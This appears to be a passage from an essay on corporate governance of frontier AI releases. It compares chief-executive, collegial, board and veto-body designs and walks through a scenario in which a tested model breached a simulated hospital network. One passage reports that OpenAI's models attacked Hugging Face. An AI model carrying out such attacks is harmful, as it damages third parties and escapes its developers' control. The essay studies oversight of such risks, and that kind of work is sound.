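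The second design would take that further step. The company's bylaws would reserve a few decisions for the board, and the chief executive could not act on them until the directors had voted in favour. If too few directors joined the call, the company could not release the model. The chief executive would still decide everything else, so this design would change the company least.

Its weak point is that part-time directors depend on management for information. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) suggest in *How to design an AI ethics board* that internal auditors or an ethics board could give directors an independent source. A board that approves releases would probably also need its own small staff, much like the Swiss Chancellery. It should also be able to question the head of safety without the chief executive present.

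### An oversight body with a veto

An oversight body can be part of the company or separate from it. Schuett and colleagues point out that insiders get information more easily and know how the company works, but that senior managers can disband an internal body whenever they like. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI said the team still existed.

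A separate body can bind the company through a contract. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram, works roughly this way. Meta pays into a trust, the trust funds a company, and that company contracts the board's members. The board had 22 members in 2023, and they serve three-year terms that can be renewed twice. When Schuett and colleagues wrote their paper, it was the only ethics board at an AI company that could make binding decisions. Even so, the worst legal consequence of ignoring such a body would be a claim for breach of contract, and a developer in a close race might decide to pay damages.

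Other ethics boards ended badly. Google closed its outside council a week after announcing it, following protests over two of the members. At Axon, which makes tasers, nine of the 11 members of an ethics board resigned when the company announced taser-equipped drones for schools without consulting them. The resignations drew attention to the plan but left only two members on the board.

Schuett and colleagues would let an oversight body choose its own later members, to keep the company from gradually reshaping it. This protects the body's independence but leaves it without outside backing, which is also a weakness of Anthropic's trust. Having three outside groups choose six of the seven members would give the body some support in a conflict. The rule on removal can follow Schuett and colleagues more closely. They would require a special majority and a special reason to remove a member, and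 would never allow removal over the substance of a decision.

Schuett and colleagues warn that requiring many members to take part in a vote (a high quorum) can bias a body towards inaction. Inaction by a board that approves releases keeps the model from being released, while inaction by an oversight body with a veto lets the release go ahead. The oversight body therefore needs a low quorum and the approving board a high one. If all seven members vote, letting three block a release is equivalent to requiring five to approve it.

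#### One supervisor instead of seven members

The newest detailed proposal, *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), rejects committees for the most important role. Every major decision at an AI developer would have a named owner, "Not a committee, function, or title". Each company would also have an independent team, headed by a supervisor who does not report to the chief executive. The supervisor could stop any activity on a short, published list, which the third design borrows. Developers would pay into a common fund, so that none paid its own supervisor directly.

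Rosenbacke and colleagues add several safeguards that a seven-member body could adopt. An emergency stop would be short, the company could appeal it quickly, and only an independent outside body could extend it. Anyone who overrode a stop would have to publish a name and a reason, and the supervisor would also have to record decisions not to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to test the stop under outside observation, because a power nobody has used may not work. Three of the four researchers disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

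The objection to committees is strongest for decisions to halt, where one person can act faster than seven and a mistake can usually be reversed. It is weaker for releases, where several independent judgements catch more errors. A Swiss-style body could also meet part of the objection by naming the executive who brings each proposal. That person would answer for its quality, as a Swiss minister does, even though all seven members vote on it.

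Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a binding stop would put the first company to accept it at a disadvantage, so they propose that it take effect only after a set number of developers have signed up. A developer that adopted the third design alone would face the same problem, and a contract would not bind a company that refused to sign it.

Other proposals would leave the final decision on each model with whoever makes it now. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes bringing four outside groups into the company to evaluate its models and safeguards, with rules on disputes and conflicts of interest. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator under the White House. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes that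 a citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, set the overall pace of frontier AI. Each of these could give a seven-member body better evidence or firmer limits.

### An ambiguous model and 48 hours to answer

Suppose a developer has finished a new model. A rival launched a comparable one on Friday and is already winning over customers. In tests, the new model broke into a simulated hospital network in three of 20 attempts, and the testers disagree about whether a criminal could get past the safeguards and use the model to do the same. The head of safety objects in writing to releasing it. At nine on Monday morning, the government asks for access to the model so that its agencies can look for weaknesses in their own networks. It wants an answer by nine on Wednesday.

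Suppose also that the chief executive, where there is one, wants to release the model. In each group of seven, four members want to release it and three do not.

| | Single chief executive | Seven executives | Board with a short list | Oversight body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday morning | Consults the heads of safety and sales | The staff office sends all seven the file | The chief executive calls a board meeting and sends the file | The chief executive notifies the body of a release planned for Wednesday |
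| Monday evening | Decides to release on Wednesday | Each member submits a written verdict | Directors question the head of safety | The member on duty suspends the release |
| Tuesday | Staff prepare the launch | The release fails with four votes; limited government access passes | The release fails with four votes; limited government access passes | Three members block the release |
| Wednesday, 9 am | The government gets a yes, and the public gets the model | Two members offer the government limited access | The chief executive offers the government limited access | The chief executive alone answers the government |

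Only the government's question has a deadline. The rival's launch makes waiting more harmful to the company, but the company doesn't have to release anything by Wednesday. If a staff office put the two questions on the agenda separately, the company could more easily answer the government quickly without rushing the release. In the table, the executives and directors agree to let a few officials use the model on the company's own computers, under supervision, while testing continues.

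The single chief executive decides fastest and could have answered by lunchtime on Monday. The danger is that one person can dismiss the head of safety's objection, and the board may learn of it only after the launch. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. Duball cites a New York Times report that the company ignored its staff's security concerns months before its models attacked Hugging Face, and that executives had pressed for faster testing.

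Four of the seven executives want to release the model, but the rule requires five votes, so they can't. Under the ordinary Swiss majority, they would have released it on Tuesday. The voting rule therefore matters more here than the number of executives. But the four need only one more vote, and might offer a colleague a bigger budget to get it. If two members cannot be reached, the other five must all agree. And if the split leaks, the government will know which executives to contact.

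The board votes on the same decisions but has less time to understand them, because its directors have a day to read a file that specialists spent weeks preparing. Directors may also come under direct pressure. In November 2026, President Trump dialled into a board meeting at the chipmaker Nvidia, which reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. Trump said afterwards, "I made the deal", according to the German Marshall Fund's *Governance of One, Accountability for None*.

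The oversight body could fail if its list covers only public releases, because the chief executive could then give the government the whole model on Wednesday morning and the body could not object. The list should therefore cover any transfer outside the company. The body's meeting rules matter too. Meta's Oversight Board normally requires two days' notice even for a remote meeting, except in an imminent emergency. Two days' notice would use up all the time available.

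A refusal on safety grounds might not end the matter with the government either. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, write that the White House lets AI companies largely regulate themselves but told them in October that reporting security incidents and repairing the harm "is not optional". Whoever speaks for the company on Wednesday needs to know which requests it can legally decline, so its lawyers should settle that before any vote.

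Under the three collective designs, the model would still be unreleased by Thursday, and four members would still want to release it. Since any member can ask for a meeting, those four could call a new vote every morning until one of the others gave in. To prevent this, the members could agree on Tuesday what new evidence would justify another vote, such as 20 more attempts on the simulated hospital with all safeguards switched on.
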